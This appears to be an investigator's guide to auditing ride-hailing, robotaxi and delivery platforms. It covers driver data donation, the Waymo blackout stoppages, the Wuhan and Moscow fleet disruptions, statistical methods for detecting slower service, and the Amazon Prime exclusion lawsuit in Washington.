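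Outsiders can start testing within days without the operator's permission, and their results may persuade someone with more power to act. *Monopoly Busters Caucus Co-Chairs Press Uber and Lyft* (Office of Rep. Chris Deluzio, 2026) reports that four members of Congress challenged Uber and Lyft after the Consumer Reports investigation.

### Data from drivers and users

Drivers can donate the platform's own records. People in Britain and the European Union have a legal right to a copy of the data an organisation holds about them. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that requests this data on drivers' behalf. They pooled the data of 258 British Uber drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024.

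In 2023, Uber introduced dynamic pricing, which let the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary independently. The audit found that average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation and counting time spent waiting for work, fell from £22.20 in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more. Uber's average share of the fare stayed at 25%, as the company maintained, so a company-wide average would not have shown that the median rose to 29% or that Uber kept a larger share of expensive trips.

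Getting this far took two years of collaboration. Each driver's data arrived in 40 to 45 files with no common trip identifier, so Binns and colleagues had to match payments to trips by their timestamps. In February 2022 the field for the passenger's fare began to hold something else, so the audit lost a year of data on Uber's share. The sample was small compared with Uber's roughly 100,000 British drivers, and drivers with grievances may have been more likely to join. Binns and colleagues also caution that changes in demand or the number of drivers could have contributed to the fall in pay.

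One of their techniques could help date an undisclosed change in an optimizer. They trained a statistical model on one year's trips and used it to predict the next year's pay. R², the usual score for such predictions, is 1 when they are perfect, 0 when they are no better than guessing the average, and negative when they are worse. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 for 2022, but one trained on 2022 scored −54 for 2023. A model trained on 2023 scored 0.89 for 2024, which suggests that pay had settled into a new pattern. The score had also dropped to about zero in 2020, when the pandemic began, so a collapse is evidence that something changed but doesn't establish that the operator caused it.

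In the United States, Calacci and colleagues built a web tool, also called FairFare, with a Colorado drivers' union. Forty-five drivers contributed records of 76,625 rides by authorizing Argyle, a payroll-data service, to retrieve their Uber histories. The tool left out Lyft because Argyle's Lyft data did not include what passengers had paid. To check the Uber data, one researcher drove while another booked rides, and they compared the figures in both apps with Argyle's.

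The collaboration also revealed a risk to the drivers. The researchers first planned to put a code in each car that passengers could scan to report their fares. Union members warned that passengers might complain and Uber might then remove the driver from the app. Removal is hard to reverse, at least in Chicago. *Rideshare Drivers Want a Fair Hearing Before Losing Their Jobs* (Walk-Morris, 2026) cites city data showing that fewer than 4% of more than 30,000 drivers removed there regained access. With Argyle, the researchers didn't need to involve passengers, but drivers had to trust another company, and a court could still order someone to reveal who had taken part.

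The donated records also provided a check on drivers' impressions. Participants guessed that Uber kept 55% of their fares, but the actual figure was 33%. Investigators should treat such testimony as a serious reason to investigate but not use it as a measurement.

Drivers who are locked out make no trips, so trip histories may not show the harm at all. Drivers' own reports can capture it. For Bloomberg's *Crowdsourcing Rideshare Driver Lockouts*, journalists built a reporting tool on WhatsApp to study the New York lockouts. They collected reports from more than 800 drivers, interviewed 118, gathered data on prices, and put six months of rides into a model of the city's pay formula. But people tend to report when something goes wrong, so to estimate how often lockouts happen, an investigator also needs to know how often drivers logged in without trouble. Perhaps a fixed group of drivers could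 be asked to record every attempt.

The data drivers can donate depends on what the app shows them. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026) studies a change at Lyft. Before the change, drivers could not see what each rider had paid. Since February 2025, Colorado has required ride-hailing companies to show drivers the passenger's payment and the driver's share on one screen after each trip. A rule like that lets every driver collect comparable records without a data service or a two-year project.

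Donated data may also become evidence in a lawsuit. In *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*, Richardson (2026) reports that Worker Info Exchange International has sued Uber in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven countries. The group's recruitment page, *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, is aimed at drivers who have lost income. Records collected through such an appeal would over-represent them, so an expert estimating the effect on all drivers needs a sample that does not depend on who feels wronged.

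### Trade secrets and privacy

An operator may reasonably fear that a rival could copy its objective function or prediction models from an audit file. That is a reason to control access, and courts routinely let experts examine confidential material under orders not to share it. An auditor could also run replays on the operator's premises and take away only the results. The operator could give the regulator a digital fingerprint of each day's logs and settings to guard against later alterations. The fingerprint would reveal nothing useful to a competitor, but it would no longer match the files if anyone edited them.

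Critics have to let others check their evidence too. Uber complains that Consumer Reports gave it data without request times, which it could not match with its own records. Chen and colleagues gave Uber their logs, and its engineers quickly found the fault. Before collecting data, an outside auditor should decide how the operator can test the findings without learning who took part.

Riders' privacy is a harder problem, because precise trip data can reveal a person's home, workplace or clinic even without a name. In the best-known American dispute, the Los Angeles Department of Transportation (LADOT) required electric scooter companies to send it the location of their scooters, including the routes of individual rentals but not riders' names, as a condition of their operating permits. Justin Sanchez, who rented scooters, sued in 2020, arguing that anyone could identify the riders on many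 of the trips and that collecting the data was an unreasonable search under the US Constitution.

In *Sanchez v. LADOT* (2022), the federal appeals court for the western states ruled against Sanchez, holding that collecting scooter location data was not a search because riders knowingly give their location to the scooter company. The judges distinguished the case from *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court protected long-term records of a mobile phone's location, because a phone accompanies its owner almost everywhere, while a rented scooter's records cover separate short trips by many people.

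The ruling helps American cities that want similar data, but it concerned a rider's rights, not a company's. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that hotels must have a chance to contest a demand for their guest records before a neutral decision-maker. A city that requests specific fields for a specific purpose, and lets the operator challenge the request first, is legally safer than one that demands everything.

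Keeping or publishing all of the data can be unwise even when there is a legal right to collect it. The usual remedy is aggregation, which replaces addresses with zones and exact times with longer intervals. This protects riders but can erase the effect under investigation. If customers on one street wait 4 minutes and an equal number of customers on the next street wait 12, a zone containing both streets shows an unremarkable average of 8.

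A city can publish aggregated data and give vetted auditors supervised access to the detailed records. Binns and colleagues divided access in a similar way on a small scale. Files with names stayed on a laptop in Worker Info Exchange's office, and the researchers received versions without names, in which a code replaced each driver's identifier. Only the organisation and the driver could reverse the code. European rules on access to platform algorithms may make such arrangements more common.

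### Comparing the sources

Sources may disagree because they measure different things, as with estimates of a platform's take rate, the share of the fare it keeps. Consumer Reports found take rates of 43% to 49.5% for Uber and Lyft in a test in Portland, Oregon, and Calacci and colleagues found an average of 30% for Uber in Colorado. Uber says its American average is about 20%.

Some of the difference comes from place and date, and some from definitions. Uber subtracts insurance costs, which it says Consumer Reports left in. Calacci and colleagues excluded rides on which Uber lost money, which raises the average, while Binns and colleagues kept them in their British figures. In Portland the drivers waited close to the volunteers who booked them, and Uber says it pays drivers less when the pickup is short. An investigator should recalculate the figures using the same definition before treating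 a discrepancy as evidence of concealment.

Operators can still conceal information, and some have reportedly shown officials a different picture from the one customers see. An investigator should therefore compare the operator's records with observations that the operator did not supply and could not anticipate. Suppose test customers, using ordinary accounts that the operator cannot recognise, make 200 requests across the city and note the time, place and result of each, and the investigator then looks for these requests in the operator's log. If all 200 appear correctly, and the requests were typical, there is 95% confidence that the log omits or misstates fewer than about 1.5% of requests. If several from the same district are missing, the investigator has found a problem with the log before using it to measure anything else.

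## Measuring a blockade: how much of the obstruction the fleet caused

When a fleet blocks streets, something else has often gone wrong too, so an investigator has to estimate how much of the obstruction the fleet caused before asking whether anyone intended it. On December 20, 2025, Waymo's robotaxis stopped in San Francisco intersections after a power cut had darkened many of the city's traffic lights. The streets would have been congested even without the robotaxis. The blackout is a useful case because Waymo and the city both gave figures to the state regulator, and the two sets are hard to reconcile.

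### The San Francisco blackout

A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city (Fortune, 2025). Videos showed Waymo cars stopping abruptly at dark traffic lights with their hazard lights blinking. Some stopped in the middle of intersections, and other drivers had to swerve around them.

The company's figures come from Waymo (2026), a set of written answers to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which authorizes robotaxi companies to carry paying passengers. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the blackout area. They had 1,593 stoppage events, stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car.

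The city's figures are in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which SFMTA filed on behalf of itself and the fire, police and emergency management departments. Between 2 p.m. and midnight, the city received reports of 42 incidents involving driverless vehicles, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA counted multiple calls about the same incident once and excluded complaints without a specific location. A quarter of the incidents involved more than one driverless car. In seven of the 42, stationary Waymos blocked public transit vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes.

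Fire department records identify three cases in which Waymos obstructed an emergency response. At 2:20 p.m., the first firefighters to reach the burning substation found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to move it so other units could get in. A disabled Waymo stopped an ambulance that was called at 5:14 p.m., which arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked a unit on its way to a fire near Grant Avenue. A dispatcher was still on hold with the company 21 minutes after the city first told operators to keep their cars away.

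Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. The calls lasted 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one staff member stayed on the line for 53 minutes. The stoppages also took up this staff time, which traffic measurements would not include.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote after a public hearing that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that figure is the number of stops. At most 829 cars were involved, so each stopped nearly twice on average. SFMTA's breakdown of its 42 incidents by source adds up to 45: 32 from the city's 311 information line, seven from 911, three from fire department leaders and three from transit operators. A few incidents may have been reported through two channels, but an investigator should ask for the underlying list.

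### The backlog of confirmation requests

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the blackout, its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. On December 20, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and cars stood still while they waited for an answer.

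A small excess of requests is enough to cause this. Suppose 20 remote workers take a minute over each request, so that they can answer 20 a minute, and 25 a minute start to arrive. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait five minutes. If requests then fall to 15 a minute, the backlog takes another 20 minutes to clear. (Waymo has not published its real staffing or response times for that evening.)

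The stopped cars may also have made the backlog worse. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed that some robotaxis in the images from that day were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggests that remote workers might have had to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. He also suggests that a poor method of sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than the shortage of workers alone would. Smith presents both ideas as speculation, but an investigator could test them using the queue of requests and the cars' positions.

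Waymo's two reassuring figures, the 7,000 crossings and the 96% of stops that ended without retrieval, don't measure how long cars were stopped. A car that stood in an intersection for half an hour and then drove across would count in both. Suppose, for illustration, that the 63 or so retrieved cars blocked traffic for 40 minutes each and every other stop lasted two minutes. Because delay on a busy road grows roughly with the square of a stop's duration, the retrieved cars would account for about 94% of the total delay. The real share can't be calculated from the percentage of stops that ended without retrieval, and it could be far lower, since some of the other cars waited much longer than two minutes and Waymo says the retrievals include cars parked out of the flow of traffic.

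### When the trouble began

Waymo and the city also give different impressions of when the problem started. Waymo told the CPUC that some signals were dark from noon, but that its cars had no notable difficulty with them in the first hours. It started calling cars back to depots at about 3 p.m., but only because its own buildings had lost power. Requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

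The city's records list earlier problems, including the car that firefighters met at 2:20 p.m. and hotline calls from about 3 p.m. One car near a fire may have stopped for a reason unrelated to the backlog, so these records do not refute Waymo's account. They are a reason to ask for hourly stop counts and average response times. If both jumped at 5 p.m., the backlog probably caused most of the stops. If stops had been rising since the lights went out, dark signals and ordinary congestion would explain more of them, and Waymo would have had more time to notice the problem.

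Most of the city's incident reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. Cars can still block streets after rides are suspended, because each one has to get to a parking place or a depot. Some people may also have called long after they first saw a stationary car. An investigator who treated 5:55 p.m. as the end of the event would miss most of the reports.

It is also unclear what prompted the suspension. Waymo has publicly linked it to the city's appeal to residents to stay off the streets. Mayor Daniel Lurie said at a news conference that he had called the company's co-chief executive and asked it to "get the cars off the road immediately", according to San Francisco Chronicle's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Both accounts may be true. An investigator should establish when the call took place and when the company made its decision,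 because an operator that acts on its own monitoring is in a different position from one that waits for a request from the mayor.

Waymo had at least one warning that the hotline could fail. SFMTA reports that during an emergency on June 8, 2025, dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes and got no effective response until the mayor texted Waymo. That episode gave the company reason to expect that dispatchers might not get through in the next emergency, though it gave no warning about dark traffic lights. Someone classifying the blackout should therefore consider the hotline's failure separately from the cars' failure.

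### Why the effect was hard to measure

SFMTA told the commission that the effect of the stopped cars was "difficult to measure". City staff keep records to run emergency services and buses, and do not normally note whether a driverless car contributed to a problem. On a day like December 20, they have little time to write anything down. Transit controllers told SFMTA they had heard of more incidents than anyone recorded.

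The blackout itself also increased demand on emergency services. Operators answered 3,978 emergency calls, compared with 2,785 on an average day, and most had nothing to do with driverless cars. The fire department received 58% more calls than usual, some of them from people stuck in elevators. SFMTA could not separate the effects of the outage from those of the stranded cars, and it argued that preparing for a larger emergency mattered more than exact attribution. That priority is sensible for a city planning for earthquakes, but anyone assigning responsibility still has no estimate of the cars' share of the disruption.

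The company's figures have the opposite weakness, because they may include stops that obstructed nobody. Waymo says that some of the 1,593 stops were unrelated to dark signals and that the total therefore doesn't measure its effect on traffic. It says some cars may have stopped because of congestion, other people's erratic driving or a routine wait behind another vehicle.

This is a fair objection to using the total, but if the total includes purely routine waits, it is broader than the reporting rule's definition. In the 2024 decision that introduced the rule, the CPUC excluded routine stops, such as waiting at a red light or yielding to another road user, unless the car then became unable to proceed without help. Waymo replies that it sometimes needs an expert to review a stop before it can tell whether the car needed the help it received.

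Accounts differ even on simple facts. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had moved its cars by hand, while the city documented at least four in which they had relocated driverless vehicles. Matching the two lists by time and place might show that some cars moved without anyone taking the wheel, or that one side's records are incomplete.

### The dispute over confidential data

Much of the information that would settle these questions exists. Under its 2024 decision, the CPUC requires operators to report the following for each stop of two minutes or more:

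- when the car stopped and when it moved again
- its latitude and longitude
- whether it blocked a travel lane, an intersection, a crosswalk, a bike lane, a transit vehicle or the path of first responders
- whether a passenger was on board
- how the stop ended and, if someone had to go to the car, when they set out and arrived.

Reports for the last three months of 2025 were due on February 1, 2026. An analyst could use the fields in these reports to exclude the cars that were out of the way and add up how long the others blocked each street. The rule refers to stops "in passenger service", so the analyst should first check whether the reports also cover cars returning to depots after Waymo had suspended rides.

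San Francisco had asked the commission to decide in advance which data would be public. The commission postponed that decision until operators had made complete confidentiality claims for the new data categories, so when the blackout came, rules were in place for collecting the data but not for sharing them.

At a conference before the commission on January 9, 2026, Waymo's representative cited trade secrets and declined to say how many cars had stalled or when, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Three days later, CPUC's *Email Ruling* (2026) confirmed deadlines for written answers and gave instructions for any party that objected to answering publicly. On January 30, Waymo volunteered the number of vehicles, the number of stops and the percentage of stops that ended without retrieval, but said it was not waiving its claim to confidentiality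 for its regular reports.

City supervisors pressed Waymo for more information at a hearing on March 2. According to SFCTA, Waymo apologized for the disruption and acknowledged that first responders should not have to remove its cars. The company did not say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote workers it had per vehicle, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

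The case for secrecy varies with the type of data. A rival could learn something useful from the staffing ratio or from several months of precise locations. It seems to have less to gain from the times and places of stops on one unusual evening, when anyone on the street could see the cars. The city could perhaps have done most of its analysis with only that day's records, under an agreement not to publish them.

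Regulators have since dealt with Waymo several times without deciding how much of the congestion its cars caused. In May 2026, CPUC staff asked how the company protects riders during major disruptions. They were satisfied with the answer and approved a large expansion of Waymo's service in August. San Diego's transit agency had protested, citing the blackout as evidence that Waymo's cars could block buses and trolleys. In CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), staff replied that road safety was the responsibility of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles and that general policy questions belonged in the commission's rulemaking.

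That rulemaking has not settled the data dispute either. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a proposed decision from September 2026, covers airports, permits and new types of vehicle, but contains no order on the confidentiality of stoppage data.

The Department of Motor Vehicles did ban Waymo's cars from state freeways that November, but apparently over a different problem. Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, reports that the department called the cars an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents. Waymo connected the order with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). An investigator should not cite the ban as a finding about the blackout.

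Waymo says that an alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and that it can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask for help less often. If Waymo replayed the evening of December 20 with the new settings, the fall in requests would indicate how much of the backlog the old settings had caused.

### Wuhan: a known effect and an unknown cause

The fleet's effect is easier to isolate in the mass stoppage of Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan on March 31, 2026. There are no reports of a citywide blackout that would have jammed the streets anyway, so an analyst could compare traffic that night with other Tuesdays and attribute most of the difference to the fleet. The cause of the stoppage is hard to establish, however, because neither Baidu nor the Chinese authorities appear to have published a technical explanation as of early December 2026.

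Because so many cars stopped at once, they almost certainly had a cause in common. That could have been a faulty software update, a lost connection, a failed server, an intruder or an instruction from someone inside the company. Each cause would leave different records:

- After a faulty update, the cars running the new version should have stopped and those on the old version should have kept going.
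- After a lost connection or a server failure, the cars' logs should show that they lost contact before they stopped, and other services on the same network may have failed too.
- After a deliberate command, there should be a record of the instruction and the account that sent it, unless someone deleted it.

How strongly official silence suggests that a stoppage was deliberate depends on how often companies and governments also stay silent after ordinary failures. Suppose an investigator starts with a 1% probability that the stoppage was deliberate, and expects silence in 90% of deliberate cases and 45% of accidents. Silence is then twice as likely if the stoppage was deliberate, so observing it raises the probability to just under 2%. If silence is equally common in both cases, the probability stays at 1%.

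A company may keep quiet to avoid lawsuits or embarrassment, and a government may not want to reveal an exploitable weakness, so their silence doesn't establish whether the cause was accidental. "Malfunction" is a reasonable working classification for Wuhan, but it is based on a brief police description, and investigators should not cite the case as a proven accident.

The official response does not help much either. The authorities paused new licences for driverless vehicles, and service partly resumed in August. A government could well pause licences after any failure on this scale and let cars back once it was satisfied with the repair, without telling the public what had broken.

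### Moscow: a deliberate jam

In the clearest reported case of someone deliberately using a fleet to block a street, the cars had human drivers. According to press reports from September 2022, hackers placed false orders that sent dozens of Yandex taxis to the same part of Moscow at once and caused a traffic jam on Kutuzovsky Prospekt, a major avenue. The hacker collective Anonymous claimed responsibility, and Yandex acknowledged an attack on its service.

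Each driver received what looked like an ordinary order, so the deception became apparent only when the drivers all arrived at the same place and found no passengers.

The operator was a victim here, so the case is no evidence that a company would do this. It does show that someone can cause an obstruction by sending false requests to a dispatch system, without changing the optimizer. An investigator who examined only the objective function and its weights would find nothing wrong, so the record of requests and the accounts that made them would matter more.

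Outsiders could see different things in the three cases:

| | San Francisco, 2025 | Wuhan, 2026 | Moscow, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they saw on the street | Cars stationary at dark signals and in traffic lanes | About 100 cars stopped on one night | Dozens of taxis converging on one area |
| Other cause of congestion | A blackout across nearly a third of the city | None reported | Ordinary city traffic |
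| Public explanation | A backlog of requests for remote help | "Malfunction", without technical detail | False orders from hackers |
| Main gap in the public record | How long and where each car stopped | Why the cars stopped | Who placed the orders, beyond a claim of responsibility |

How vehicles move before they stop is one of the few clues to intent that outsiders can collect. When a fault disables a fleet, most cars should stop roughly where they already were. In Moscow, the taxis first travelled to the same place. An investigator can therefore compare where each vehicle stopped with where it was half an hour earlier and where it usually works.

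Testing for convergence can mislead in both directions. Cars can converge on one street because of a mapping error or a real surge in demand, and someone could block a district without any convergence by disabling the cars already in it. Convergence is therefore a reason to request the orders and instructions behind it. A claim of responsibility is also only a lead until records support it, since groups sometimes take credit for what others did.

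### A procedure for estimating the fleet's share

An investigator can estimate a fleet's contribution in five steps, using outside evidence first and adding the operator's logs if they become available.

1. Choose comparison days. SFMTA's comparison of 42 incidents with six shows that reports rose sharply during the blackout, but it cannot separate the fleet from the power cut, because the earlier Saturday had neither dark signals nor a backlog. A better comparison is a day with the same outside problem and a fleet that kept moving. Since Waymo says its procedure worked in smaller outages, records from one of those would be a good start. Several ordinary Saturdays would help as well. Even if incidents occurred independently at random, counts of 42 and six would be consistent with a true increase of anything from three to 20 times.

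2. Establish the time of onset. Plot the outside problem, the fleet's stops, the operator's response times and the traffic delays on one timeline, in intervals of 15 minutes or less. A stop that began before the queue around it may have caused the queue. One that began afterwards may be a result of it, although it can still make matters worse. Bus positions and traffic cameras are valuable here because neither depends on the operator or on busy staff writing things down.

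3. Find the share of blocked sites with a fleet vehicle. Select intersections at random within the affected area and check footage for both blocked and clear ones. San Francisco's 42 incidents cannot supply this share, because every one of them involved a driverless car. Suppose a survey of 100 intersections produces these invented results:

| | Blocked | Clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary fleet car present | 16 | 6 | 22 |
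| No stationary fleet car | 24 | 54 | 78 |

A fleet car was present at 16 of the 40 blocked intersections, or 40%. But 24 of the 78 intersections without one, about 31%, were blocked too. At that rate, roughly seven of the 22 intersections with a fleet car would have been blocked anyway, so the fleet accounts for about nine of the 40 blockages, or 23%. Even this estimate may be too high if some of the cars stopped because the intersection was already blocked. The timeline from the second step can identify those cases.

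4. Measure duration. Add up the minutes for which fleet cars blocked a lane, and list the longest stops separately, because a few of them may cause most of the delay. If the operator gives only a count, calculate a minimum. Waymo's 1,593 stops of at least two minutes amount to at least 53 hours of standing still, with no upper limit that an outsider could calculate. For emergency vehicles, record each delay individually, since an average would conceal an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late.

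5. Test how sensitive the result is to under-reporting. Reports of driverless cars rose sevenfold in San Francisco. If annoyed residents were twice as likely as usual to report a stopped car, the true increase was 3.5-fold. If overworked staff recorded only half as many incidents as usual, it was 14-fold. To explain the whole rise, reporting would have had to become seven times as likely, while emergency calls of all kinds rose by 43%. Since most of the 42 incidents came through 311, the investigator should also check how much traffic that line had.

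A second, independent list of incidents can help estimate how many are missing from both. Suppose residents' videos show 30 incidents in the same area and period, and ten of them are also among the city's 42. The city then recorded a third of the incidents in the videos. If it recorded a third of all incidents, the total is about 126. This estimate is likely to be too low if large or long blockages are more likely to appear on both lists, and too high if the investigator fails to recognise that two differently worded reports describe the same car. A range for the fleet's share, with the assumptions behind each end, is therefore better than a single figure.

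## Measuring a delay: finding slower service that no single delivery reveals

An investigator can detect slower service to a district only by comparing average delivery times. The investigator has to collect data on enough trips to rule out chance, avoid finding patterns that are not there, and choose a fair comparison. Two American disputes over parcels and letters show how much such measurements can establish.

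### How many trips it takes

Suppose customers in district A wait 6 minutes for a car on average, and customers in district B wait 7. Single waits vary widely, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 4 minutes. If the waits follow a bell curve, a random customer in B waits longer than a random customer in A only about 57% of the time. An investigator can therefore learn almost nothing from one slow car, or from one fast car that the operator offers in reply.

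Averages over many trips are much steadier. The standard error measures how far luck alone would typically move the difference between two averages. With n trips in each district, it is

SE = √(4²/n + 4²/n)

| Trips in each district | Standard error (minutes) | One-minute gap, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.66 | 0.2 |
| 16 | 1.41 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 1.8 |
| 400 | 0.28 | 3.5 |
| 1,600 | 0.14 | 7.1 |

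By convention, analysts call a gap statistically significant if luck alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. The gap must be at least about two standard errors to meet that threshold. With 1,600 trips in each district, it is about seven standard errors, so luck is no longer a plausible explanation. The true gap is probably between 0.7 and 1.3 minutes.

An investigator can estimate in advance how many trips to request. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap, the number of trips needed in each district is roughly 16 times the square of the standard deviation, divided by the square of the gap. That is about 250 trips for a one-minute gap and 1,000 for a half-minute gap.

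The formula treats every trip as independent, but the same rain or football match can affect many trips on the same evening. Suppose the 1,600 trips come from 20 days, and waits on the same day in the same district are slightly correlated, at 0.05. The standard error rises to 0.31 minutes, so the gap is now only about three standard errors. An analyst can avoid the problem by calculating the gap between the districts for each day and treating the 20 daily gaps as the data. This also cancels out any bad weather that slowed both districts equally.

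Records of completed trips also leave out customers who never got a car. If one in ten customers in B gives up after 15 minutes, the average wait for completed trips may still be 7 minutes. Including the abandoned waits raises the average to 7.8, which still understates the delay because it treats each customer who gave up as if a car had arrived at that moment. The analyst should therefore report abandoned and expired requests alongside the average wait.

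### The danger of testing everything

An analyst who tests each of 200 districts in each of 12 months runs 2,400 tests. At the 5% significance level, about 120 of them would be false alarms even if the fleet treated every district alike. About 60 of those would wrongly flag a district's service as unusually slow.

Someone who already suspects an operator of punishing a particular district would have about a one-in-four chance of finding at least one month in the year that seemed to confirm it. Several significant months aren't conclusive either, since about four of 200 districts would have three or more by luck alone.

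The best protection is to fix the hypothesis in advance. A suspicion of coercion usually concerns a particular place and date, such as a district whose council imposed a fee in March. Before opening the data, the investigator can write down which district to test, over which months, against which other districts and by what measure. That leaves a single test with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The operator's expert should make the same commitment, because an expert who can choose among the average, the median and the share of waits over ten minutes may find one that hides a real gap.

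An analyst who has no specific suspicion and has to search should use a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 2,400 tests, a gap must reach about 4.3 standard errors, and the example's gap of seven would easily exceed that.

The correction also makes real delays harder to detect. If the 1,600 trips are spread over a year, each month has only about 133 per district, and the same one-minute gap is about two standard errors. It would have only about a 1% chance of passing the corrected threshold in any given month. A month-by-month search can therefore miss a harm that one test of the whole year would easily detect. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the flagged results, so it suits a first screening to find where to look more closely.

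Auditors can also check the results against a second period of data, in which only about three of 120 false alarms would recur in the same direction. The new data also give a fairer estimate of the gap's size, because chance tends to exaggerate the gaps that stand out in a search. If possible, the second period should come from before the operator learned of the investigation, since an operator that knows about it can improve service to the district in question.

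### Comparing like with like

A gap too large to be luck may still have an innocent cause. Suppose customers in both districts wait 5 minutes by day and 9 minutes at night, but a quarter of A's requests come at night and half of B's do. The averages are again 6 and 7 minutes. With enough trips, the gap is seven standard errors, even though the fleet treats the two districts identically at any hour.

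The investigator should therefore compare districts that are alike in distance from the centre or the depot, in the number and timing of requests, and in road access. A district reached by a single bridge will have slower pickups than one with a dozen roads in, whoever runs the fleet.

An analysis can also adjust for too much. Suppose an operator steers drivers away from B, and an expert then shows that B's longer waits disappear once the analysis accounts for the number of drivers nearby. The calculation may be correct, but the shortage of drivers is how the operator caused the delay. Adjusting for demand raises the same problem, because customers may stop requesting cars that rarely come. Matching districts on figures from before the dispute avoids this problem.

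Where earlier records exist, the investigator can compare how much waits changed instead of how long they are. If waits in B rose by two minutes while waits in similar districts rose by half a minute, the extra rise is a minute and a half. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of any lasting disadvantage, such as the bridge, from the comparison. It depends on waits in the districts having moved together before the change, which data from several earlier periods can help to show.

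### Amazon's delivery exclusion in Washington

In December 2024, the District of Columbia's attorney general sued Amazon over deliveries to ZIP codes 20019 and 20020, where most residents are Black (Axios, *D.C. sues Amazon for excluding majority Black ZIP codes from Prime delivery*, 2024). The attorney general's press release, *Attorney General Schwalb Sues Amazon for Secretly Excluding Ward 7 & 8*, alleges that in June 2022 Amazon secretly stopped using its own branded trucks there and relied instead on UPS and the US Postal Service, which it knew were often slower. About 48,000 members of Prime, Amazon's subscription service, kept paying the full price of $139 a year or $14.99 a month.

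A separate private lawsuit gives four years of figures. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) lists the percentage of Prime packages that arrived within two days of checkout:

| Year | 20019 | 20020 | Whole District |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 60% | 59% | 56% |
| 2021 | 73% | 72% | 67% |
| 2022 (exclusion from June) | 48% | 48% | 69% |
| 2023 | 25% | 24% | 74% |

Each percentage is based on hundreds of thousands of packages, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Geography is not a plausible explanation either, because the two ZIP codes had faster service than the District as a whole before the change. Their service had also improved along with the rest of the city's from 2020 to 2021, which makes the comparison more trustworthy.

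Between 2021 and 2023, the share of packages arriving within two days fell by about 48 percentage points in the two ZIP codes. It rose by almost 8 points in the whole District, so the difference-in-differences is about 56 points. That estimate is too small because the District average includes the two ZIP codes, which lower it. Excluding them, using the package volumes in the complaint, shows that the share in the rest of the city rose from 65% to about 77%, which brings the estimate to 60 points.

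The complaint is also unclear about what its volume figures count. Its text describes them as counts of all packages, which would mean that deliveries to the two ZIP codes fell by 80% in two years, to about eight a year for each member. If they instead count only packages that arrived within two days, total deliveries fell by 39%, to about 33 a year for each member, and the share arriving within two days fell by about 65 percentage points. The second reading seems more plausible for people who pay for a delivery subscription, but an auditor would ask Amazon which is correct. Either way, deliveries to the two ZIP codes fell far more than in the District as a whole, perhaps because residents gave up on ordering. The percentage of packages that arrive quickly does not measure that loss.

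The yearly figures also give a rough date for the change. If service in 2022 matched 2021 before the change and 2023 after it, then 20019 had the faster service for about 47% of the year and 20020 for about 50%. That puts the change between June 20 and July 1, close to the date of the alleged decision. This estimate assumes that orders came evenly through the year. If residents ordered less once deliveries slowed, the change happened earlier. Weekly figures would give a better estimate.

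According to the complaint, Amazon's algorithms choose a carrier for each package before a warehouse labels it. Excluding a ZIP code removes Amazon's own network from the options, so the software can only choose between slower carriers. Each choice could pass an audit on its own. One plaintiff came close to detecting the pattern by sending orders to their parents' address in another ZIP code, where the packages arrived within two days.

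Customers who asked Amazon about the delays did not learn of the exclusion. The attorney general alleges that representatives told them slow deliveries were "never on purpose" or implied that each was a one-off.

Amazon did not deny changing its deliveries. According to *DC AG Sues Amazon for Failing to Deliver Prime Membership Benefits* (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2024), the company said it acted after carjackings and other crimes against its drivers, and only to protect them. It also denied deceiving anyone, saying that customers see an expected delivery date at checkout.

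The delivery figures show that service became much slower in two ZIP codes, and roughly when, but not why. To test the safety explanation, an investigator would need the incident reports from before June 2022 and a comparison with areas that had similar crime but kept Amazon's trucks. According to the complaint, company policy allows narrower suspensions, down to a single block or address, and calls for a review of each exclusion every six months. The investigator should therefore ask why Amazon excluded two whole ZIP codes and what each review concluded.

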